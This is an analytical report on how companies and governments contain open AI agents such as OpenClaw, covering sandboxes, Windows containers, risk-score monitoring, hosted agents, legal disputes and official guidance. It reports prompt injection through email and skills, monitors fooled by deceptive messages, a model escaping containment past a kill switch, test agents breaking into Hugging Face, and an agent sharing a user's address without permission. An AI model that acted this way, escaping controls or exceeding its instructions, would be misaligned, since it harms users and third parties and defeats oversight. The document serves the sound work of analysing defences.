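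Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* argues that Nvidia has a bigger commercial opportunity. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all run inside OpenShell without changes, so if businesses made it their standard, Nvidia would control the limits on agents that use its competitors' models.

The usual reply is that the code is open, which is a fairly strong argument here. Pirch and colleagues were able to attack NemoClaw, publish which attacks succeeded and fix a bug in its installation. Red Hat, which sells software to businesses, contributes to OpenShell and is building it into its own products. If Nvidia began steering OpenShell towards its own sales, others could keep developing a separate copy, though they couldn't do the same with Sentry, which is tied to the chip.

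NemoClaw is good evidence that a company can put firm limits on an open agent without changing the agent's code or asking its developers. Singapore's IMDA advises people to isolate agents, and Microsoft could build containment into Windows, but users have to seek out NemoClaw themselves and then choose its rules. Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, from May, told users that they could adjust every control and that each change would alter the risk.

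The Personal setup, which sounds like the right choice for a home user, lets any program in the sandbox contact almost any address through the two ports that carry web traffic. OpenShell doesn't inspect what the program sends or ask for approval. The limits on files and the protection of model keys remain, but an agent that reads mail could send the whole inbox to a stranger. Nvidia says to use Personal only with trusted prompts and data, which excludes an inbox because it is full of text from other people.

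Nvidia has a reason to offer such a loose option, because an agent that books appointments has to visit websites that nobody thought to list in advance. Under the Restricted setup, it would stop and ask at each new one. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and start granting too much. They also argue that security shouldn't depend on expert knowledge. Nvidia could reduce that dependence with little effort by supplying ready-made rules that let an agent read mail without sending it, or add calendar entries without inviting guests. Its engineers already know which requests perform which actions, and very few people running OpenClaw at home will ever work that out.

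## Microsoft's containment of agents in Windows

NemoClaw protects only the people who seek it out. Microsoft could reach far more people because it makes the operating system that many agents run on. In 2026, it first told customers to keep OpenClaw off their ordinary computers, then later helped OpenClaw run on Windows.

### From a warning to a Windows app

In February, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) described OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", meaning that it runs software and acts on text from strangers while holding logins that keep working. Microsoft's security researchers considered it unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. They advised anyone who had to test it to use a separate or virtual machine, with dedicated accounts and no sensitive data. They also advised testers to check the agent's saved notes for instructions that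 nobody had given it, and to expect to wipe the machine regularly.

The researchers warned that an attacker who gets in through a malicious skill may add a scheduled task or give another app permission to use the account. Deleting the skill at that point wouldn't end the attack, so they recommend rebuilding the whole machine.

This is sound advice, but it removes much of the reason to use OpenClaw. An agent on a spare computer with an empty mailbox can't clear its user's real inbox. Microsoft accepted that most organisations might be right not to use it, and told those that went ahead that "you are responsible for the blast radius".

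Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared OpenClaw with a virus. The comparison fits the amount of access OpenClaw has, but users install OpenClaw deliberately. Microsoft nevertheless built Scout, a sandboxed product based on OpenClaw. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, OpenClaw's creator also approached Microsoft about working together, and Microsoft helped build a Windows app that became a test case for its new containment system. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced that OpenClaw could run inside that system.

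The app answers only half of the February warning, because an agent in a container can still misuse a real mailbox.

### How Execution Containers work

A program on Windows can normally open almost any file its user can open. Microsoft Execution Containers let a developer give an agent less access than its user has. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft released an early preview after its June conference and the finished version in October.

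The agent's developer or a company's administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations the agent may use. Windows enforces the policy while the agent runs. The policy is stored where the agent can't change it, so a misled agent can't give itself more access.

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's files and may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works. It might also try to finish faster by changing those settings, which could take the site down. A suitable policy lets the agent read the settings but prevents it from changing them, whatever the model outputs.

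Developers can choose to run a single plugin, only the code that the model writes, or the whole agent in a container. OpenClaw's own sandbox leaves its gateway outside, but OpenClaw's Windows version can run the gateway in a container.

They also choose between two kinds of container. Process isolation limits which files and network destinations one program can reach. It starts quickly, which suits coding agents, and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses it. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account, with a desktop and clipboard separate from the user's, so the agent can't read a password the user has just copied or type into the user's open windows. Windows also records the agent's activity under that account, so an investigator can tell whether the agent or its user deleted a file.

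A program that finds a flaw in Windows might still break out of either kind. Microsoft cited research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and said it planned to add small virtual machines, which put a stronger barrier around riskier work. It already rents companies cloud computers on which an agent can run entirely apart from the employee's machine, which is the closest match to its February advice.

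When a container blocks an agent, the agent can explain which permission it lacks, look for a safer way to do the task or ask the user for help. This makes containment less frustrating, but it also gives a misled agent a chance to talk its user into granting more access.

### Who gets the protection

Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* describes Execution Containers as a developer kit and a policy model, not a product that customers buy. They contain an agent only if its developer has adopted the kit. Otherwise, the agent keeps running with its user's access. In October the supported agents included OpenClaw, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Nvidia's OpenShell, with support for Claude Code and Hermes still to come. Even in a supported agent, the developer largely determines how strict the container is by default.

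It is less clear which editions of Windows include the containers. Collab365's *Microsoft adds sandboxing for AI agents on Windows* listed only the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11 for the preview, which would leave out Home, the edition on most consumer PCs. But Microsoft said in June that the building blocks were for both consumer and business systems. Millward reported that the October release was available on Windows 11 but did not name an edition.

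The tools for supervising agents cost more. Two guides from the trade blog Digital Matters, *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) and *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026), describe most of the licences.

| Protection | What a customer needs | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution Containers | Windows 11 and an agent that supports them | Released |
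| Defender's scanning for prompt injection | Any Windows computer using Microsoft's antivirus | Announced in June as available |
| Basic list of a company's agents | A Microsoft 365 Business plan | Released |
| Finding agents on employees' computers | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, a business security licence | Released for Windows |
| Risk scores that restrict an agent's access | Microsoft 365 E7, at $99 per user a month, or the Agent 365 add-on with Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 | Preview |

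At that price, E7 would cost a ten-person business $11,880 a year, although it includes much more than agent controls. In October, Microsoft promised that Intune, its service for managing company computers, would "soon" let administrators set rules for the containers, but only for agents that already support them.

A home user gets Defender's scanning and whatever containment the agent's developer has built in. Microsoft could do more for these users at little cost. Its business software can already recognise OpenClaw, so Windows could warn anyone who starts it outside a container. Users could ignore the warning, but they would at least know that the agent could access everything they could.

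### Risk scores and Guardian Agents

The searches Microsoft published in February looked for programs and commands containing the names "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot", so they would have missed a renamed copy. Microsoft's newer tools also started with OpenClaw, but by October they could find 60 kinds of agent on employees' computers, up from 25. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reported in November that the number was rising to 65, and that administrators could restrict any agent they hadn't approved.

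Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, explains how Microsoft plans to supervise approved agents. Each agent gets its own identity, so an administrator can cut off the agent without locking out the employee who uses it. Each agent also gets a risk score based on its logins and its activity on the computer, in the cloud and over the network. The score rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended.

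The system limits an agent more tightly as its score rises. The agent may first become read-only. Its riskier actions may then need a person's approval, and at the highest scores the system isolates or stops it. For example, if an agent that sorts a company's invoices started deleting them, making it read-only would save the remaining invoices and still let it answer questions about them. This step would help less if someone had tricked the agent into looking through confidential files, because it could keep reading them.

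Guardian Agents, part of Microsoft's Project Perception system of security agents, investigate when another AI agent's risk score changes. Security staff describe the result they want in a playbook, and the Guardian Agents carry out the work. They can recommend containing the suspect agent or contain it themselves. People still set the policies and decide which actions need approval.

The argument for automating this is the number of agents. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered over 50 million agents in its Agent 365 service since May. If one in a thousand had a suspicious change in its score on a given day, the customers' security staff would have 50,000 cases to investigate.

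But Microsoft has given a reason to doubt Guardian Agents. Its security chief, Hayete Gallot, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them, because they pursue results without regard to an organisation's norms. Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* described the plan as fighting rogue bots with more AI. Guardian Agents may therefore share the weakness of ClawKeeper's Watcher, which a deceptive email could also fool.

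Guardian Agents have an advantage over the Watcher because the score that alerts them draws on login and network records that an attacker can't change by sending a hostile email. Their mistakes should also be easier to undo, since a company may lose an afternoon's work by wrongly stopping a harmless agent but can lose a customer list by trusting a harmful one. An attacker might exploit this caution by provoking false alarms until the company's useful agents stop working.

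Microsoft released Project Perception in November, but the risk scores were still in preview. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) presented the new controls as part of Project Perception and the E7 licence, so most individuals running OpenClaw will never have them.

### A seller of agents that can block its rivals

Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, which competes with Claude Code and Codex. It also sells software that companies can use to find and block those two competitors on their computers. The adviser Mark Neely points out in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells* (2026) that "Microsoft sells the watcher" and so profits from the fear that its warnings create.

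Neely nevertheless takes the warning seriously, because companies rarely disparage products on which they have staked billions, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. This argument is only partly convincing, since Microsoft loses little by telling customers that no model can be trusted if that leads them to buy a more expensive licence. The incidents with OpenClaw are better evidence that the warning is true.

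Microsoft replies to the charge about rivals that the customer's administrator decides which agents are approved. Its posts leave the policies to developers and administrators. This is a good answer to the accusation that Microsoft itself blocks Claude Code, since employers have always been able to forbid software on their own computers, and CrowdStrike sells a similar control.

Microsoft has also treated its competitors fairly evenly so far. Its discovery tools look for GitHub Copilot as well as rival agents. Execution Containers are open source, also work on macOS and Linux, and supported Codex and OpenClaw in their first full release. Microsoft is extending its agent identities to agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and others.

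But administrators decide using information from Microsoft, which designs the risk score, chooses which agents its tools recognise and sets the default options. If Copilot tended to get lower risk scores than Claude Code because it shares more data with Microsoft's security software, an administrator might ban Claude Code even though no one at Microsoft intended that. Microsoft could reduce this concern by publishing what raises a score and letting outsiders check whether the same action affects two agents' scores equally.

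The reply also assumes that there is an administrator, which rules out most home users.

### The dispute over the Windows kernel

Microsoft was also in this position in 2006, when it was preparing to release Windows Vista. For years, security firms' products had modified the running Windows kernel to intercept malware. The 64-bit versions of Vista included PatchGuard, which shut the computer down if it detected such changes. Microsoft argued that the changes made Windows unstable and that malware used the same methods to hide.

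McAfee and Symantec accused Microsoft of shutting them out, and McAfee complained in a full-page newspaper advertisement. Microsoft had begun selling its own antivirus product, OneCare, a few months earlier, so it was setting the terms for its competitors. Other firms, including Sophos, said they could work with PatchGuard. The European Commission also took an interest, and in October 2006 Microsoft agreed to build official interfaces for security products. It kept PatchGuard, and security firms could still run their own drivers, which are programs that work inside the kernel.

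In December 2009, as part of a wider settlement of competition complaints, Microsoft gave the Commission an undertaking to document any Windows interface used by its own security products and make it available to competing ones. The undertaking required equal access but didn't require Microsoft to give anyone access to the kernel, so Microsoft could have moved every security product out of the kernel, provided that it moved its own too.

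On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers an update containing new detection rules. The rules made its driver look for a 21st piece of data when the software had supplied only 20, so the driver read memory that it shouldn't have. When an ordinary program does this, only that program crashes, but CrowdStrike's driver ran in the kernel, so Windows crashed too. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair many by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

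A Microsoft spokesman said afterwards that the company couldn't close off Windows as Apple had closed macOS, because of its 2009 undertaking. The Commission answered that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law and had never raised such a concern. The Commission's argument was more convincing, since equal access outside the kernel would also have met the undertaking's terms. But Microsoft first had to build a platform that worked as well outside the kernel, and it spent the next two years doing so with security firms. ThreatRoundup reported in November 2026 that the platform was ready for general use on Windows 11.

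Microsoft learned from the dispute that it could restrict access to Windows if it gave competitors a usable substitute and accepted the same limits itself. It also learned from the outage that customers hold Windows responsible when another company's code crashes it. The security firms learned that deep access can turn a small mistake into a worldwide failure. They also had reason to get promises of equal treatment before moving out of the kernel, because outside it they depend on interfaces that Microsoft designs.

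For agents, equal treatment would mean that GitHub Copilot and Scout are subject to the same containers and risk scores as their rivals, and that CrowdStrike's tools can monitor as much of an agent's activity as Microsoft's Defender can. The 2009 promise may help CrowdStrike, because it concerned security software, but not Anthropic or OpenClaw's maintainers, whose products Microsoft's tools restrict.

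If Microsoft made containers compulsory for agents, developers would probably complain, as McAfee did in the kernel dispute, that it was using security to control the market. That dispute suggests that such complaints needn't stop Microsoft from tightening Windows, as long as its own agents follow the same rules.

### What Apple and Google do

Apple began phasing out security firms' access to the macOS kernel earlier, in 2019, when it gave them an interface outside the kernel. The CrowdStrike outage didn't affect Macs, but that proves little about Apple's design, because CrowdStrike sent the faulty update only to Windows computers.

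macOS also asks the user before a program opens folders such as Documents or controls other apps. These permissions can be too broad for an agent. One that needs to read the user's iMessage history requires Full Disk Access, which also opens their stored mail and other apps' data. When a user starts an agent from the Terminal, macOS usually treats the agent's requests as the Terminal's, so the agent can use permissions that the user granted to the Terminal long before. Apps from Apple's Mac App Store have to run in a sandbox, but users can install OpenClaw without going through the store.

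Google's Android is stricter. It gives each app a separate system account and private storage, so an agent installed as an app can't open a banking app's private files. The main way around this is Android's accessibility access, which was designed for people with disabilities and lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. A user who grants an agent this access gives up much of the protection.

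Apple and Google have both built a narrower way for assistants to act. Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions let developers offer particular actions, such as creating a calendar entry, without giving assistants access to the whole app. A mail app could let an assistant search messages but not send any, a limit that is hard to set with a network rule.

A limited interface such as App Intents protects the user only if the agent can't get broader access another way. On a Mac, OpenClaw can bypass App Intents by running a command or using the browser. Android can block more of these routes because it has isolated apps from each other since its first release. Windows and macOS have to support decades of programs written to open any of the user's files, and applying Android's rules to all of them would break many. Agents are new enough that Microsoft and Apple could apply stricter rules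 to them than to older programs, provided that the system can recognise an agent when it starts.

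## Companies that host agents or shut them out

Microsoft and Nvidia put limits on agents that other people wrote. A large company can also run the agent itself, which gives it control of the model, the computer and the logs. Or it can refuse to deal with agents it doesn't run. OpenAI and Meta now run agents for the public, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon have tried refusing outside agents in some form.

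### OpenAI and the OpenClaw Foundation

OpenAI has influence over OpenClaw but does not own it. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February after turning down an offer from Meta, and OpenClaw passed to a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would keep supporting the project.

This arrangement doesn't let OpenAI switch off the copies people already run. The foundation's project can change the software only in its next release, and that includes the default setting that leaves the sandbox off.

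OpenAI says it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally with sandboxing, automatic review, identities for the agents and records of their activity, rather than relying on that default. People who install OpenClaw at home have to set up similar protections themselves.

OpenAI has mixed interests in OpenClaw, because it earns money when OpenClaw users call its models and sells a hosted agent to people who find OpenClaw too risky or too much work. This is not evidence that OpenAI is holding OpenClaw back. But OpenAI employs the project's creator and has promised to support the project, so it is well placed to pay for safer defaults, and it already knows which protections it wants for itself.

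### Where Dots and Muse run

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and OpenAI announced dots three weeks later. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026) says dots can do tasks such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing code. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them more ambitiously as "built to handle everything".

Each dot, an always-on OpenAI agent, has its own computer and browser on the company's servers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Users can also give a dot access to their own laptop, which brings back some of the risk that a separate computer avoids.

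Muse also gives each user a separate virtual machine in the cloud. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. The agent, its files and its tools run in a closed cell inside the virtual machine. Administrator powers inside the cell don't extend to the rest of the machine, where Meta keeps the safety software and the user's real credentials. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections, among other things. Anything the agent sends to the outside world has to pass a checkpoint called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

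This is close to what NemoClaw does for OpenClaw, except that Muse users don't have to find it, install it or write its rules. Muse can connect to email, Instagram, Facebook, cars and home devices, and can write its own connections to other services.

OpenAI relies more visibly on limiting what a dot does unasked. A dot looks for ways to help without waiting for a request, but it does this background research with read-only tools and can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser during it. A hostile email that the dot reads at this stage therefore can't make it send anything out immediately, although the email could still influence what the dot proposes next. Any action that follows goes through a separate check. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set their own rules.

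Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a user who stores a login in the password manager 1Password checks the site's address and approves the login, and the model never sees the password. OpenAI says a dot should ask before making a payment or booking, and that users must take the most sensitive steps themselves, such as transferring money or changing a password. But once the user has approved a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, without asking for approval again.

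| | OpenClaw on default settings | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A machine the user chooses | OpenAI's servers, and the user's laptop if allowed | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
| Passwords | On disk, often within the agent's reach | Hidden from the model for approved 1Password logins | Outside the agent's cell |
| Check before acting | None for most commands | Separate check, with the user's approval for purchases | Sentinel, for contact with the outside world |
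| Who can fix a flaw | Maintainers, but each user must update | OpenAI, for everyone | Meta, for everyone |
| Who can stop it | The user | The user or OpenAI | The user or Meta |

### What hosting fixes

Hosting removes the cause of OpenClaw's first big problem. Muse users don't decide whether a control page is reachable from the internet, and they can't choose a one-letter password for it. They also don't have to install updates, so Meta can fix a security flaw on every virtual machine at once.

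However, users have to wait for the company to fix a flaw. *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 22 September that Meta knew of a security flaw in Muse but had not commented on it or issued a patch. Muse users who hear of a flaw can disconnect accounts or stop using Muse, while OpenClaw users can change a setting or edit the code.

Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for a valid report of such a flaw, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against a single user. Few volunteer projects could match these rewards, which give researchers a good reason to tell Meta first. The rewards also suggest that Meta expects some injections to work. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and OpenAI says its own defences reduce the risk from hidden instructions but "do not eliminate it".

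A successful attack could spread further among hosted agents because they all use the same model and checks. An email that got past a company's defences one time in 200, the rate at which attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the public contest, would work about 500 times if an attacker sent it to 100,000 users. The company might notice the same email arriving everywhere and block it for the remaining users, which nobody could do for 100,000 separate copies of OpenClaw. Hosting therefore favours the defender only if the company notices the attack quickly.

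Some harm doesn't look like an attack. TechSpot reported that Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace, without permission, and invited the stranger over. Sellers often give buyers an address, so a checkpoint on outgoing messages could hardly identify the problem without a record of what this seller had agreed to. Asking the user before sharing an address for the first time would have been enough to prevent this, and Meta, which owns both the agent and the marketplace, could easily add that step.

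The security expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would love the help but doesn't trust either Muse or Dots with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that attackers could exploit the agents, and that the agents might "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". He also thinks the big companies rushed them out without enough security. Kovetz runs Silverfort, which sells login protection, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the address incident supports his worry about agents exceeding their instructions, and both companies concede that attackers could exploit them.

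The charge of rushing is harder to judge. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and outside researchers attacked it in a private bounty programme before the launch. OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before it announced Dots, and launched Dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra instead. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the newer model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenClaw users who want the most persistent model available have to make that decision themselves.

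GPT-6 Astra is a strong substitute. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says this calls for stronger safeguards. If those safeguards failed, a booking assistant built on such a model could do far more harm than removing a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

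### When companies lost control of their own agents

OpenAI was testing its own agents in July when they broke into Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

The break-in is relevant because it happened even though OpenAI had every control that hosting offers. OpenAI had trained the model, it ran the computers, and it could have read the logs and stopped the agents at any point. Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, had none of those controls. But agents under test are very different from a personal assistant, so the break-in doesn't show how often Dots will go wrong.

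OpenAI has also published a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic issued a report in October on unintended actions by its own models. Both companies had trained the models and were running the agents themselves, so they had the controls that hosting provides.

A company that hosts agents keeps logs, but they help only if someone checks them in time, and the people affected can't check them. Summer Yue could see that OpenClaw was deleting her inbox, but the owner of a website that a company's agent has misused may have no connection to that company and depends on it to notice and report the problem.

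Once a company notices a problem, hosting helps a great deal because the company can restrict or stop all of its agents at once. This control can still fail. TechSpot reported in September that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and a kill switch didn't work.

OpenAI could publish its list because it had records to search. No one holds such records for OpenClaw, so most of its known incidents are ones that a user or victim happened to notice and describe in public. OpenAI's list therefore doesn't show that company-run agents misbehave more than open ones.

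### More personal data with one company

Users trade personal information for a more useful agent, as the title of AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) suggests. OpenClaw users who rely on a commercial model make much the same trade, because the model provider receives every email the agent opens. But the saved logins, the transcripts and the agent's notes stay on the user's machine. With a hosted agent, the company that runs the model also holds most of that data.

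Meta says it keeps a user's data on their virtual machine, and that only limited data leave it, to run the model and report on how the system is working. This meaningfully limits how data move within Meta, but the virtual machine is on Meta's cloud. Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram and makes most of its money from advertising. A user who connects an inbox to Muse adds their receipts, appointments and private letters to what the company can already learn from their social life.

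A company's own staff and contractors may also become involved in an agent's work. In an internal experiment, Meta had human contractors handle some of Muse's phone calls, and one contractor made a racist remark during a call. Meta dropped the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns. People who ask an AI agent to make a call probably don't expect a person to make it.

OpenAI lets customers on personal plans decide whether it may train models on their data. The setting, "Improve the model for everyone", covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps as well as chats, though its name doesn't make this obvious. Xcelcor also points out that users can't view, change or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but the dot keeps those it already has. OpenClaw is better here, since users can open, correct or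 delete its notes and so can find a poisoned one.

Employers also have to choose whether to allow agents. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that from 18 November dots became available by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces unless an administrator opted out. An employer that has spent the year removing OpenClaw from its laptops may now have a hosted agent it never chose. It can turn that agent off with a setting, but it has no such control over OpenClaw on an employee's home computer.

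### Cutting off subscriptions

Anthropic sells access to Claude either for a flat monthly fee or through an API key billed by use. The flat fee appealed to people who ran OpenClaw, because an agent that works all day can use far more of the model than the same money would buy through the API. Early in 2026 Anthropic barred customers from using subscription logins in other companies' tools, and in the spring it told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw. In February Google restricted the accounts of some subscribers who had connected OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding tool.

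Both companies gave the load on their systems as the main reason. The limits had more to do with price than safety, and they had little effect on what an agent could do, because OpenClaw users could still buy an API key. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list in August, months after Anthropic's change, was running on Claude.

A model provider could go further and refuse all requests from OpenClaw. The provider can't always tell which program sent a request, so some users would get around a ban by disguising theirs. Others would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenClaw already works with several, including models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A developer can't cut off a user who has downloaded its model, and users without powerful hardware can rent the same model from several hosting companies.

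The switch could also leave users less safe. The attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried on OpenClaw succeeded far more often with a downloadable Qwen model than with GPT-5.5. This is only one comparison, and some open-weight models may resist attacks better than Qwen did, but OpenClaw's maintainers also advise users to choose a strong model. If a provider turned OpenClaw users away on safety grounds, it might push them towards a model that is more vulnerable to attack, and it could no longer see what their agents were doing.

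It makes more sense for a provider to cut off one customer than to block a whole program. If a provider sees someone using an agent to break into websites, cancelling that person's key stops the agent at once and forces the attacker to set up again elsewhere. The provider can do more good by keeping its other customers and training the model to stop and ask.

### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

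Websites can also refuse agents, and they have a stronger reason to. The booking service was the only party that owed anything to the gym customer who lost a place, since that customer had no contract with the agent's user, its maintainers or Anthropic.

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. The agent used each user's Amazon account with the user's permission but without Amazon's. In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred the agent from the site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

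On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that ban. The judges thought Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user accesses the site through the agent, not Perplexity. The court also said that a ban would "impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

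Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Amazon lost again on 10 September, when the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Rijo goes a little too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. The court was deciding whether to keep a temporary ban while the case continued, so Amazon could still win the case, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. A shop that loses an injunction also doesn't have to serve agents. TechSpot reported in late September that Amazon had blocked Muse by technical means, on the ground that it didn't identify itself properly, and was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

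The court's reasoning fits OpenClaw well, since OpenClaw runs on a machine the user chose and often in the user's own browser. It fits Muse and Dots less well. When a dot opens a shop's website, the request comes from a computer that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI's model chooses what to click. A later court might still treat the user as the visitor, but it would have more reason to doubt that the user is.

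Technical blocks, however, work better against hosted agents. A website can recognise traffic from a large company's servers, while an OpenClaw agent using its owner's everyday browser looks like its owner. Amazon may therefore keep out agents backed by a company that can fix mistakes and answer complaints, but let in agents backed only by their users.

Blocking agents also stops a lot of harmless activity. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* (2026) cites the security firm Human Security's finding that only 3% of agents' shopping activity in 2025 involved checkout or payment. Most of the rest was presumably browsing products and prices. Amazon has a commercial reason to discourage such browsing, because an agent comparing prices doesn't spend time on advertisements. The 3% figure predates Muse and Dots, so the share may have risen since.

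A shop worried about rogue purchases could let agents browse but ask for further verification at the checkout. World, a company Altman co-founded that verifies people by scanning their eyes, has released a tool called AgentKit to confirm that a real person is behind an agent's purchase. Giving one of Altman's companies an eye scan is excessive for an everyday purchase, and an ordinary confirmation on the customer's phone would serve much the same purpose. This would also work for purchases made through OpenClaw, even if the shop couldn't tell that an agent was making them.

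### Moltbook's terms under Meta

Soon after buying Moltbook, Meta gave the site full terms of service, under which users agree that they are "solely responsible" for their agents and for anything those agents do or fail to do. Gizmodo wrote that users are responsible for their agents because the industry doesn't want to be.

Holding users responsible for their agents is partly reasonable. Meta doesn't choose the model, skills or instructions of an agent that visits Moltbook from someone's laptop, and a user who tells an agent to harass people there should answer for it. An agent can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a person has to be responsible for it, and the user is the easiest to identify.

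Weeks before the sale, Moltbook's unsecured database had let anyone take over any agent on the site. If that happened again, an intruder could post abuse through a user's agent, and the word "solely" would appear to make the user responsible even though the site's owner had failed to secure the site. The user would also appear to be responsible if the agent obeyed a malicious post that Moltbook had displayed to it. Meta can search for such posts and remove them, while a user's agent encounters them one at a time, often while the user is asleep.

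The terms also bind only Meta and its users. They can help Meta if a user complains, but someone an agent harms outside the site never agreed to them. Meta has taken on the work of containing Muse because it built and runs that agent. On Moltbook, it runs the site where other people's agents meet and read each other's messages, so it has less control than it has over Muse but much more than any single user has.

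## Government rules for making and running open agents

A government can impose duties on people who never agreed to them and punish those who ignore them, whereas Meta's terms for Moltbook bind only its users. But in 2026, governments mostly gave advice about open agents. The main exceptions are China's orders to some state employees and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which puts heavy duties on companies that sell software and much lighter ones on organisations that give it away.

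| Measure | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore: framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Advisory |
| Singapore: OpenClaw case study and security notice, May 2026 | Anyone who runs OpenClaw | Advisory |
| United States: work on agent standards and identity | Developers and organisations | Advisory |
| Five countries' cyber security agencies: joint guidance, 2026 | Organisations | Advisory |
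| China: notices to state bodies and banks, March 2026 | Their employees | Binding on those employees |
| China: OpenClaw guidelines, March 2026 | Users, businesses, cloud providers and developers | Advisory |
| China: national policy on agents, May 2026 | Regulators and industry | Advisory for companies until regulators write detailed rules |
| China: safety framework and industry convention, autumn 2026 | AI companies | Advisory |
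| EU: reporting of attacks and severe incidents | Manufacturers | Binding since 11 September 2026 |
| EU: security requirements for products | Manufacturers | Binding from 11 December 2027 |
| EU: duties of open-source stewards | Organisations that sustain free software | Binding from 11 December 2027, without fines |
| EU: guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, July 2026 | Manufacturers and developers | Advisory |

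### Singapore's advice to users

Singapore's IMDA launched its framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in January. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as guidance for organisations that holds humans ultimately accountable. It has four parts:

1. Assess the risks and limit them in advance, for example by restricting an agent's tasks and data.
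2. Make people meaningfully accountable, for example by deciding which actions need someone's approval.
3. Use technical controls when designing, testing and running the agent.
4. Help users act responsibly, through training and clear instructions.

On 14 May, IMDA applied all four parts to OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of other government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It advises against using OpenClaw for anything critical, which for a company means core production systems and systems that hold sensitive data, and for an individual includes payments and sensitive personal data. Almost every inbox contains sensitive personal data, so someone who followed this advice strictly couldn't use OpenClaw to manage email, one of its most popular tasks.

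IMDA also recommends running the agent on a separate machine, such as a spare device or a rented cloud computer. It warns that an ordinary container or virtual machine may not isolate the agent well enough by itself, and suggests also restricting network access. The agent should have its own accounts and passwords. For instance, if the agent sends email from its own address, the user can close that account after an attack and keep their own.

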